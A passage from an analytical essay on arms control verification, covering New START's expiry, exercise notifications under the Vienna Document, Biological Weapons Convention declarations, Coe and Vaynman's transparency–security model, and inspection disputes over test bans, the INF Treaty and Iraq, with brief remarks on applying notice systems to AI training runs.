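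Russia's promise is some evidence that it did not want an immediate build-up, since a government set on one would have had little reason to offer a freeze that its rival might accept. Without verification, the promise is much weaker evidence of how many warheads Russia has deployed.

The missing information matters more because both countries can add warheads to their existing missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks and, over many months, add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines. At their theoretical maximum, both deployed arsenals could nearly double. Loading weapons on this scale would probably be noticed, but the early stages might not be. The federation expects planners on both sides to use worst-case estimates in place of the missing information, as American planners did in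 the late 1950s.

The public may also learn less. The Senate had required the executive branch to report on the treaty every year and to certify that American satellites and other technical means could adequately monitor Russian compliance. These requirements applied only while the treaty was in force, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't*.

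### Showing weapons to satellites by appointment

Three months before New START expired, Morić, a physicist at Princeton, and Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, proposed a way to check its limits without inspectors, called Cooperative Technical Means. In earlier treaties, each state promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Under this proposal, it would help them by extending the Cold War practice of opening missile silos to satellite view at agreed times.

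The two sides would first resume their data exchanges and notifications, giving inspectors a list to check against satellite images. The inspecting side would then choose a silo or a submarine in port and name a time, and the hosts would open the hatch as the satellite passed. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry painted codes that a satellite could read. Inspectors would also search the images for the cranes and lorries that surround a silo during loading. Specialists at the Sandia laboratory estimated in 2000 that loading Russia's SS-18 missile took about 12 hours, so a satellite would have to pass overhead at shorter intervals than that.

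How well this would work depends partly on the cameras. The best ordinary commercial images resolve objects about 30 centimetres across. One such image of a submarine with its hatches open shows five bumps that could be either missile canisters or watertight seals. Government satellites do better. In August 2019 Trump tweeted a secret photograph of a failed Iranian launch, and amateurs worked out from it that American satellites could resolve 10 centimetres or less. Even with a perfect camera, analysts could mistake an inflatable dummy for a missile.

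Warheads are the difficult part, as they were in 2024. Morić and Korda suggest that the hosts could remove a missile's nose cone and show the reentry vehicles to the satellite. The satellite could not distinguish a warhead from a decoy, but the count would give an upper limit on the missile's warheads. Alternatively, the two sides could again assign each missile a fixed number of warheads, as START did. This would be easy to check from orbit, but the number would be awkward to choose. A number below the missile's capacity would let a country add warheads that were not counted, while counting every missile as full might put both countries' official totals above 1,550 without either having added any.

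Morić and Korda claim that their scheme could match the transparency of New START if everybody cooperated, but they also say that it would at first be less likely to detect violations. The second claim is easier to believe. SALT II, a 1979 agreement on missiles and bombers, is a reasonable precedent for their scheme. The US Senate never ratified it, but both superpowers observed it until 1986 and monitored each other with satellites and other intelligence.

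It is less clear that the proposal would overcome Russia's objections. Putin complained in 2023 that the Americans kept trying to get into Russian nuclear facilities, and a scheme without inspectors would address that complaint. But Russia also stopped sending data and notifications, which had never required a foreigner to enter the country. Its conditions for returning to the treaty concerned Ukraine and the British and French arsenals, which better cameras would not address.

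### The case that such treaties restrain nobody

Some critics think arms control itself is mistaken. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, David Trachtenberg (2025), a former Deputy Under Secretary of Defense, argues that Russia and China are building up their militaries to overturn the international order, and that more transparency would not change that aim. He points to a long record of Soviet and Russian cheating, including violations of the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and cites the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control works best when countries need it least. He favours talking to Moscow but not negotiating with it. Other critics argued in 2010 that Russia would probably reduce its forces with or without New START, in which case the treaty would not have restrained Russia.

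In *No Losers*, Perkovich accepts much of the record but interprets it differently. He notes that the Soviet Union built a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk but then corrected the violation. He suggests that a state may cheat because the military balance has shifted since it signed. If so, adjusting the terms might do more good than abandoning the treaty. He adds that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements while the United States has tended to withdraw from them, and that many governments now doubt the word of the United States as well.

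The critics are right that inspection cannot stop a government that no longer cares about being caught. New START's inspectors could count warheads but not remove them, and Russia eventually refused to let the inspectors onto its bases. But the United States learned of the refusal within a day, much sooner than it would have learned of a secret programme.

The years since 2020 also suggest that fear of inspectors was not Russia's main reason for restraint. The United States estimated that Russia stayed close to the limit for at least four years after the last inspection, although nobody could check this precisely. The critics of 2010 would have predicted this if the limit merely matched the force that Russia wanted anyway. It fits less well with Trachtenberg's view that Russia has no interest in mutual restraint. Lavrov's condition suggests another explanation, that Russia held back because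 it expected the United States to match any large increase. Such restraint can survive without inspectors as long as each side believes it would notice a large build-up by the other. It is weaker against a small excess, which one side may suspect without the other being able to disprove it.

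## Military exercises and biological laboratories: notices that a cheat could also send

New START's notifications were useful largely because inspectors could check them by visiting the bases. Two other arrangements have depended much more on the notices themselves. Since 1975 European and North American governments have promised to tell each other in advance about large military exercises. Since 1987 members of the treaty against biological weapons have exchanged annual forms about their laboratories. A government with something to hide can still send the required notices and forms. The exercise notices nevertheless seem to have helped for a while, but the laboratory forms did not expose a huge Soviet weapons programme.

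### Telling an exercise from an invasion

An army preparing to attack moves troops, tanks and fuel towards the border, and so does an army on a large exercise. The Soviet Union and its allies held exercises in and around Czechoslovakia in 1968 before invading it. NATO planners therefore had some reason to fear that a Soviet manoeuvre might be the start of a war, and Soviet planners had the same fear about NATO.

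In the Helsinki Final Act of August 1975, 35 states promised to give 21 days' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. Inviting observers was optional, and the Soviet Union had to report only exercises within 250 kilometres of its European borders.

The same states agreed on stricter rules in Stockholm in September 1986. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, they spent much of the first eighteen months debating the conference's purpose. The Soviet Union and its allies preferred general declarations, while NATO wanted concrete measures such as notices and inspections. Moscow did not signal that it would accept on-site inspection until the last summer of the talks. The final dispute was over how large an exercise could be before a state had to report it. NATO accepted higher thresholds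 than it had wanted, though its military advisers thought this would make little practical difference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*.

The Vienna Document replaced the Stockholm rules in 1990, and governments have revised it several times, most recently in 2011. The main rules changed as follows:

| | Helsinki (1975) | Stockholm (1986) | Vienna Document (2011) |
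|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises a state must report | over 25,000 troops | from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | from 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | optional | required from 17,000 troops | required from 13,000 troops |
| Inspections a state must accept | none | three a year | three a year |

Observers came by invitation, two from each state, to see for themselves that an announced exercise was not threatening. Their hosts gave them maps and daily briefings. Inspectors came because another state suspected a breach, such as an unannounced exercise. Under the Stockholm rules, the host could not refuse an inspection by saying the suspicion was unfounded. It had to answer within 24 hours and let a team of up to four into the country within 36. The team then had 48 hours to search the area by land or air.

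Hosts could keep inspectors out of military installations, ships and vehicles. This hindered the inspectors little, because they were looking for a division in the field and did not need to see inside a tank. It also made inspection easier for the hosts to accept than having a missile opened.

The Stockholm rules on forecasts were probably the most awkward for an aggressor. A state could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless it had listed the exercise in a calendar by 15 November of the previous year. For more than 75,000 troops, the deadline was a year earlier. A government that wanted to hide an attack behind a very large exercise therefore had to announce the exercise more than a year ahead or openly break the rules.

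The rules had one large loophole. Because armies sometimes test whether their troops can move without warning, states could wait to announce such alerts until they began, and had to invite observers only if the alert lasted more than 72 hours. In late February 2014, Russia called a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops while its soldiers were seizing Crimea.

### Did the notices calm anyone?

The Stockholm rules took effect in January 1987, and that August American inspectors watched a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Over the next few years states announced their exercises and hosted each other's officers. They added further measures in both the Vienna Documents of 1990 and 1992, according to an official text reprinted by the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH (1997). They probably would not have extended the system if the first notices had alarmed them.

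It is much harder to show that the notices caused the calm. In the same years Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles and announced large troop withdrawals from Eastern Europe. Either step would have reassured NATO more than a calendar of exercises. Both alliances also had satellites that could photograph large formations, so by the reasoning Lindley applied to the Golan Heights, the notices should have added little to what the two sides already knew. But the notices did give the purpose of an exercise and its end date, which a photograph could not show.

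Some armies also adapted to the thresholds. Czechoslovak critics complained in 1988 that the number of exercises large enough to report had dropped from 30 in 1986 to 17 in 1987, and that West Germany was holding divisional exercises of 10,000 to 12,000 men to stay below the limit. They regarded this as concealment, but the smaller exercises were also a modest success for the rules, because an exercise of 12,000 men provides less cover for an invasion than one of 25,000.

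### The empty chair in Vienna

The Vienna Document also has a procedure for unannounced troop movements. A worried state can ask another to explain "unusual" military activity, and the other has 48 hours to reply. If the reply does not satisfy it, the worried state can call a meeting with the other state, and then a meeting of all members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which oversees the document.

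Ukraine used this procedure on 11 February 2022, when Russia had about 100,000 soldiers near its borders, according to the BBC's *Ukraine seeks meeting with Russia within 48 hours to discuss build-up*. Russia replied eight hours late and did not address the substance, according to the British foreign ministry's *Foreign Secretary statement on Russia's failure to turn up*. In a second reply on 14 February, Russia said that it was conducting no significant activity that it had to report and would therefore attend no meetings, according to its spokeswoman in Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*. Its delegation in Vienna called the exercises "routine and scheduled", TASS reported.

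Russia denied that there was anything to explain and stayed away from the meetings of 15 and 18 February. In the statements in the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting* (2022), Ukraine estimated that 126,500 to 150,000 Russian troops were near its border and in Crimea, with more than 1,800 tanks. Russia had announced that some units were going home, but Canada said that satellite images showed more arriving, and asked, "If what Russia claims is true, what do they have to hide?" Germany and France noted the announced withdrawal and promised to hold Russia to its word, though they had seen no convincing sign that troops were leaving.

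Belarus, by contrast, came to the meetings when the three Baltic states asked about Union Resolve 2022, a joint exercise with Russia due to run from 10 to 20 February. But it insisted in the Belarusian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022) that its presence did not mean it accepted the procedure. It also claimed that the exercise was too small to report. Lithuania answered, in the OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting* (2022), that a Belarusian general had said in January that almost all of the country's armed forces would take part, together with Russian units, which had to mean more than 9,000 troops.

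Belarus also invited Lithuania and Latvia to observe the exercise from 18 to 20 February. On the 20th, when the exercise was due to end, Belarus announced that the Russian troops would stay. Four days later, some of those troops invaded Ukraine from Belarusian territory.

Inspections were the normal remedy for a false statement. But Russia and Belarus had suspended arms control activities on their own territory, citing Covid-19. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Belarus fails to provide explanations of military exercise "Union Resolve-2022"* (2022) called this reason a pretext, and Canada complained that Russia kept inspecting other countries during the suspension.

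How much should Russia's refusal have changed anyone's mind? Suppose an observer had put the chance of an invasion at 30%. She thought that a state planning to attack would refuse to explain itself 80% of the time, and a state that was only exercising 20% of the time. After a refusal, her estimate should be

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

But Russia had also refused to explain a build-up near Ukraine in April 2021, and no invasion followed that spring. If the observer concluded from this that Russia would refuse 60% of the time even when it planned nothing, the estimate would rise only to 0.24 / 0.66, or about 36%. A refusal is weak evidence when the state often refuses anyway. In mid-February 2022, President Zelensky still said he had seen no proof of an invasion in the coming days. The governments that expected one relied mainly on satellites and spies.

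The Vienna Document remains formally in force. According to the Arms Control Association, the Russian defence minister said after the invasion that there was no prospect of carrying it out, and that without trust its inspections became a source of intelligence. Graef (2025) thinks the future of such measures depends on ending the war, after which the OSCE could help to monitor a ceasefire and reconsider the rules on exercises.

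### The annual form on laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectorate. Members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year instead, and sent the first forms in 1987. They extended the form in 1991, and it now covers:

- laboratories that handle the most dangerous microbes, and national programmes of defence against biological attack;
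- unusual outbreaks of disease;
- policy on publishing research;
- relevant laws;
- weapons and defence programmes since 1946;
- factories that make human vaccines.

For most of the system's history, fewer than half of the members sent a form in any one year. In the early 2020s, about half of the more than 180 members did. A missing form is therefore poor evidence of a weapons programme, since it may mean only that a small health ministry had nobody to fill it in.

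From 1987 the Soviet Union sent declarations that did not mention its biological weapons programme. It was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official custodians, yet it was secretly violating the convention on a vast scale. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s, supposedly to develop civilian medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat.

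The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and Russia admitted on its form for that year that it had had an offensive programme until March 1992. Like India's admission about its chemical weapons, this was believable, but Washington regarded it as incomplete. In recent years Washington has judged that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

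In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to let each other visit biological sites, beginning with non-military ones. American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian experts visited sites in the United States and Britain, including property of the drug company Pfizer. The three governments never agreed on how to visit military laboratories, and the process had lapsed by about the mid-1990s. Inspectors saw only the places their hosts were willing to open, so the visits could not resolve the most serious suspicions, which concerned the military laboratories.

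### Why a visit to a laboratory settles so little

Even full access might not have satisfied the visitors. Almost all military technology also has civilian uses, yet states have managed to limit some of it. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that success in limiting a technology depends on two properties. A technology is distinguishable if outsiders can easily tell its military use from its civilian use, and integrated if armed forces and the civilian economy use it widely, for many purposes.

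If outsiders cannot tell the uses apart, they need more intrusive monitoring to detect a violation. If the technology is highly integrated, that monitoring exposes more secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Putting the two together gives four situations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | long-range missiles since 1970: limits with various kinds of monitoring | warships: limits checked mainly by each state's own intelligence |
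| **Hard to distinguish** | nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, recent drones: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last of these the "dead zone". Biotechnology belongs there because microbes are too small to see, many have both peaceful and military uses, and a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow a weapon. A vaccine institute has legitimate reasons to keep dangerous bacteria, so finding them there does not show a violation. To show that nobody is misusing them, the institute may have to open its research records, which could expose a company's commercial secrets to the inspector.

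Nuclear inspectors need close access because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But this access reveals relatively little about a country's other activities, because nuclear plants are usually isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. When West Germany considered such inspections in 1967, its officials feared industrial espionage, but they did not expect inspectors to learn much about its other military forces. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that there was no German bomb.

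The best evidence for the theory comes from technologies whose military and civilian uses became easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles shared boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both before it would accept a freeze on missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets on large open pads, and the Americans no longer demanded inspections. Vaynman and Coe had earlier argued that better satellites made the SALT agreement possible. Vaynman's account with Volpe gives more weight to the change in what the satellites could see on the ground, and American intelligence estimates from 1962 and 1971 support it. Satellites themselves became harder to classify as civilian or military. Once a civilian spacecraft could dock with another satellite either to repair it or to wreck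 it, three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed.

The biological case is a less convincing test. The theory predicts that states will not reach agreement on such a technology, but in 1972 they did. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as support for their theory because its lack of verification made it a flawed institution. That is partly fair, but it suggests only that states may sign a ban in the dead zone if they don't insist on verifying it. They also group biological technology with only four others, including motor vehicles.

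### The protocol that failed in 2001

From 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added mandatory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials said it would not catch determined cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. These two objections match the two parts of Vaynman and Volpe's argument.

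Technology was only part of the explanation, because European allies of the United States had the same kinds of laboratories and drug companies and were prepared to accept the protocol. They presumably thought an imperfect check was better than none, or that they had less to lose from it.

Members returned to the subject in December 2022 and set up a working group on compliance, verification and other matters. They asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, and in any case before the next review conference, due by 2027. The convention still has no inspectorate in 2026.

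### What a notice can prove

The two systems had similar weaknesses on paper, but an exercise notice was easier to prove false. If a state gives notice that 15,000 troops will train in a certain area and leave on a certain day, other states can watch whether this happens, because the forces are large and in the open. Each exercise that ends on time makes the next notice a little more credible, and one that overruns is a warning. The exercise in Belarus provided such a warning on 20 February 2022, though very late. Belarus's false claim about the size of the exercise had been useful to its neighbours even earlier, because they could compare it with what its own general had said.

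A laboratory declaration contains no comparable prediction of a visible event, so the Soviet forms could remain false for years without being contradicted. They became evidence against Moscow only after a defector had supplied the facts, which were enough to show that it had cheated.

A missing notice is stronger evidence of cheating when innocent states rarely withhold theirs. Among European states that routinely announced their exercises, an unannounced concentration of troops stood out. A missing laboratory form doesn't stand out, because innocent states often fail to submit them too, and Russia's refusals had become common enough by 2022 to lose some of their value as evidence. A new system of notices, such as one for AI training runs, would therefore be more informative if nearly everyone took part from the start and rivals could observe at least some of what each notice described.

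## Inspections accepted and refused: nuclear tests, missiles and Iraq

Inspectors can check the claims a state makes in a notice or a form, but most states have kept them out, including some that had nothing forbidden to hide. In the mathematical model behind Coe and Vaynman's account of Britain's interwar refusal, a state can always prove that it is not arming by letting its rival look everywhere, so fear of secret cheating should not be enough to prevent an agreement. Coe and Vaynman argue that agreements can still fail because a rival who looks everywhere also learns how to defeat the state it is inspecting. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

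### Two conditions for a deal

In the model, two states divide the issues they dispute in each of many periods. One of them could secretly arm. The other, the monitor, gives it a better share than it could otherwise get in return for not arming, and withdraws this reward if it discovers cheating. In a "closed" deal, the monitor relies on its own satellites and spies. The deal holds if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

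The symbols have these meanings:

- δ is how much a state values the next period relative to this one.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon.
- τ is the chance that the monitor detects a period of secret work that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, meaning what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. It is also the most the monitor can offer as a reward.
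- k is the cost of one period of secret work.
- G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than if the monitor caught and punished it.

The left side is what a cheating state should expect to lose, and the right side is what it should expect to gain, minus the cost of developing the weapon. The state loses the reward if the monitor catches it, and also if the weapon works, because the model assumes that a newly armed state reveals its weapon to bargain. That assumption suits a bomb better than a tool for breaking into foreign networks, which is most useful while its victims do not know about it.

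Some illustrative numbers show how the condition behaves. Let δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1 and S = 2, where 1 is the value of everything in dispute for one period. If G is 8, the condition becomes

0.19 + 1.71τ ≥ 0.66

so the monitor has to detect secret work with a probability of about 27% per period. Doubling the gain raises the requirement to about 72%, and doubling the speed of the secret work has almost the same effect:

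| Gain from arming (G) | Chance that a period's work succeeds (λ) | Detection chance the deal needs (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | none |
| 8 | 10% | 27% |
| 16 | 10% | 72% |
| 8 | 20% | 68% |

In the table's second row, a state that kept cheating would have a 29% chance of getting the weapon before the monitor caught it. The chance falls to 13% in the third row. The table changes one number at a time, but in the full model the gain and the surplus depend on each other, so real cases would not follow the table so neatly.

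If satellites and spies are not good enough, the state that could arm can help the monitor by admitting inspectors or reporting what it does. This raises τ, but it may also improve the monitor's prospects in a war or an arms race. An "open" deal therefore has to meet a second condition:

1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here W is what the monitor could expect from attacking the other state while it is open to inspection. N is what the inspected state could expect from a conflict once it had armed, and V is what it would get with no deal. The 1 on the left stands for the current period. The right side is the value of everything in dispute from now on, which is 20 when δ is 0.95.

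The monitor may be tempted to break an open deal by exploiting its access, and the inspected state by expelling the inspectors and arming. No division of the 20 will hold if these two options are together worth more than 20. Suppose, again for illustration, that the gain is fairly small, with N at 12 and V at 8. W can then be at most about 11.7. If the monitor could expect 10 from a conflict without inspections, the deal could survive access that raised that figure by 1.5, but not access that raised it by 2.

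Coe and Vaynman prove that, without the trade-off, some level of imperfect inspection would always support a deal, however tempting the weapon. They also extend the model to two states that can both arm and inspect each other, and show that a trade-off too severe for even one of them prevents a deal with mutual inspections.

Inspections are harder to accept when other secrets lie close to the things inspectors need to see. Plants that make uranium or plutonium for bombs are large and few. Turning the material into a warhead takes much less space, and the explosive tests it requires resemble ordinary munitions work, so verifying a ban on that step could require inspections of many military bases. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives.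 A data centre that trained both commercial and military models would raise the same difficulty.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in October 1958. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe how scientists from both blocs had met in Geneva that summer to work out what instruments could detect. The scientists concluded that 170 control posts could pick up explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Instruments could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit some of the sites of unexplained tremors.

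For some years they asked for 20 visits a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory. That implies about 100 such tremors annually. If inspectors had chosen among them at random, and had always recognised a test site when they stood on one, their chances would have been these:

| Inspections a year | Chance of exposing a single secret test | Chance of exposing at least one of ten |
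|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

Real inspectors would have improved the odds of finding a test by going to the most suspicious tremors first. But they might have reached the right valley and still found nothing, because the evidence lay deep underground.

The number of inspections the United States demanded fell over time. By the end of 1962 the administration considered eight to ten enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspections would work. In March 1963, according to The Harvard Crimson, the American figure was seven. The Soviet Union usually offered three. It withdrew that offer in late 1961, insisting that each country's own instruments would do, and a year later again offered two or three.

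A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts two informal conversations in 1962 between the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, and the Soviet deputy foreign minister, held without an interpreter. The Soviet side apparently believed afterwards that the United States would accept two to four inspections, and on 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept the "offer". Dean maintained that he had mentioned eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes. Soviet negotiators kept citing the lower figure for months.

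When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev said he would permit no inspections. The negotiators turned to a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and finished it in ten days. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It also allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to keep testing underground, which they did routinely.

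Khrushchev's own explanation fits the trade-off well. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His son gave the same fear as the reason for rejecting Open Skies. The Americans did want to look around. Burr and Montford report that Eisenhower and others saw inspection partly as a way of opening Soviet society to "qualified observers".

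But fear of exposure does not easily explain why Moscow would accept three inspections but not seven. If one team could discover Soviet weakness, three could too. In January 1963 the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin called the offer of two or three inspections an expression of good will, meant to help overcome the Americans' "internal difficulties", according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*. On this view, Moscow never thought the inspections necessary and offered them to give Kennedy something to show the Senate. It therefore had little reason to add more when the Americans said these were not enough.

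### A sensor at the factory gate

Twenty-four years later, in 1987, the two superpowers signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which did let inspectors in. It abolished their land-based missiles of intermediate range, including the Soviet SS-20, which could reach much of Europe. Satellites could not count these missiles as reliably as missiles in silos, because their mobile launchers could change position at night.

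During the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, with almost unlimited access to any site connected with missiles. Soviet negotiators refused. The proposal carried little risk for the Americans as long as they could expect the Soviets to refuse. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, expecting the Soviet Union to be blamed for rejecting them.

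In the second round, from 1985, the Soviet Union began to accept inspections. Gorbachev proposed very intrusive ones to the American Secretary of State in April 1987. His chief INF negotiator pointed out that the Americans now wanted to stop at the factory gates, while the Soviet side was prepared to let inspectors inside. Some of this was probably bluff, but it forced officials in Washington to consider what Soviet inspectors in American plants might learn about stealth technology and radar. Critics called the original idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it seemed to entitle the Soviets to inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections at all. The chief American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, later wrote that the demand for near certainty had begun "to look like a very expensive trade off".

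The hardest case was a Soviet factory that assembled both the banned SS-20 and the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles were identical, and both left the plant inside canisters. Opening every canister would have settled the matter but would also have shown the Americans the details of a missile still in service. American engineers found a narrower test:

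1. Inspectors stayed outside the factory and watched its exit.
2. A canister that might hold a banned missile passed through an X-ray scanner at the gate.
3. The scanner measured the second stage, whose dimensions differed between the two missiles.
4. If the measurements matched the SS-25, the canister went on its way unopened.

The treaty allowed this permanent watch at one factory on each side. Inspectors also visited to check the initial declarations, see missiles destroyed, confirm that sites had closed, and look at certain places on short notice. Both governments understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, and the Americans accepted that risk. The Soviet side monitored the scanner closely and later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the agreement permitted.

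The gate sensor is the best evidence for Coe and Vaynman's theory, because it changed what inspectors would learn without changing the missiles or the rivalry. The sensor probably was not enough on its own. Soviet leaders also changed their minds about what they had to hide. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the disorder of Soviet divisions. The civilians outvoted him. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, thought the inspections were fairly harmless, and Gorbachev may have welcomed outside scrutiny of his own generals.

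This second change is awkward for the model. The disorder was as real in 1986 as in 1981, and an enemy could have used knowledge of it in either year, but the leaders' opinion of how much that mattered had changed. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, accept that a government's view of how much secrecy it needs can shift in this way. But if a government's willingness to admit inspectors is the main evidence that it considers the trade-off mild, analysts cannot then use the trade-off to explain that willingness. Coe and Vaynman partly avoid this circular reasoning, because Politburo records and memoirs show the reassessment taking place before the treaty was signed.

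### Iraq's palaces

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and created a commission of inspectors, UNSCOM, to verify that it did. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators established that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, but that Saddam Hussein meant to resume them once the UN lifted its sanctions. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for most of those years, although they would have found no active weapons programme even with full access.

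Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam resisted inspections to protect himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown and had supported uprisings and coup plots. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with the plotters. The sites the inspectors most wanted to see were also the most dangerous for him to show. His palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, but he lived in them, and a tour would reveal how his guards protected him. Inspectors also needed to question the staff of the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes, but that office also ran his personal security.

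The pattern of obstruction supports this account, since almost all the visits that Iraq blocked or delayed involved such places. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that fear for the regime might also explain it. By 2002 the American belief that Iraq's weapons programmes continued rested almost entirely on presumption. The lack of direct evidence did not seem surprising, because Iraq had shown before and after the Gulf War that it was good at concealment.

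Obstruction, like Russia's refusal to explain its troops in 2022, is weak evidence of guilt if an innocent state would probably behave the same way. Consider an analyst who at first thought Iraq was as likely to be armed as disarmed. If she believed that an armed Iraq would obstruct inspectors 90% of the time and a disarmed one only 10%, seeing obstruction would make her 90% sure that Iraq was armed. If she had known that a disarmed Iraq would obstruct them 80% of the time, to protect Saddam, she would have been only 53% sure.

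A better-known explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he might still have the weapons, which would mean that, like Khrushchev, he was relying on a false reputation for protection. Coe and Vaynman report that Koblentz found no evidence for this explanation and a good deal against it. They say that American inquiries after the war also favoured it, or blamed Saddam's wish to frighten enemies at home, and so missed the motive revealed in the recordings. A wish to deter Iran would not explain very well why the trouble centred on the palaces and the security office, since uncertainty about any large factory would have served the same purpose.

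Other scholars, including Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, have argued that inspectors could never have proved that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman answer that inspectors could in principle have watched every possible site, and that an American team established the truth at modest cost after the invasion. That is true, but the team worked in an occupied country after the government had fallen, when the search could no longer endanger the regime.

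They also claim that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. This is harder to accept. Washington wanted to remove Saddam as well as his weapons, so proof that the weapons were gone might not have satisfied it. Saddam also intended to rearm after sanctions ended, so intrusive inspections would have had to continue indefinitely.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral body can ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state has complied and keeping everything else confidential. UNSCOM was formally such a body. But after the CIA used it to spy on Iraq, Iraq had good reason to treat the next inspector as a spy, and assurances from the United Nations could do little to allay that suspicion.

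### Who decides what is adequate

Governments usually promise "adequate" verification. The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues in *The Politics of Verification* (1999) that adequacy is a political judgement. Seismologists can estimate the chance of detecting an explosion of a given size, but they cannot say how high that chance has to be, because that depends on how much harm an undetected test would do and how dangerous the world would be without a treaty.

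Experts can measure the model's τ, but the τ that a deal needs depends on G, which is a matter of opinion. The test-ban debate shows how far opinions can differ on the same data. Eisenhower's secretary of state, Christian Herter, would have accepted an imperfect verification system because he thought a fair chance of discovery would discourage cheating. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, agreed that a test ban carried some risk but thought the United States would face more risk without one.

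Coe and Vaynman put less weight on domestic politics. In their view, hawks and doves disagree mainly about how tempting cheating is and how well the monitor can detect it. If inspections posed no security risk, the two countries could adopt whatever level satisfied the most suspicious faction, and the disagreement would end. This reasoning works for a senator who wants more inspectors, but not for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who argued in April 1963 that only an energetic programme of American tests "in all environments" could secure superiority in nuclear weapons. More inspections in the Soviet Union would not have met that objection. The chiefs eventually accepted the limited treaty on condition that the United States continued testing and improved its own means of monitoring.

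People who would rather have no agreement can also demand more inspection, since a demand the other side is sure to refuse is a respectable way to end talks. Egel and Vaynman do not attribute that motive to anyone, but they warn that domestic pressure for more openness than compliance requires may cause a deal to fail.

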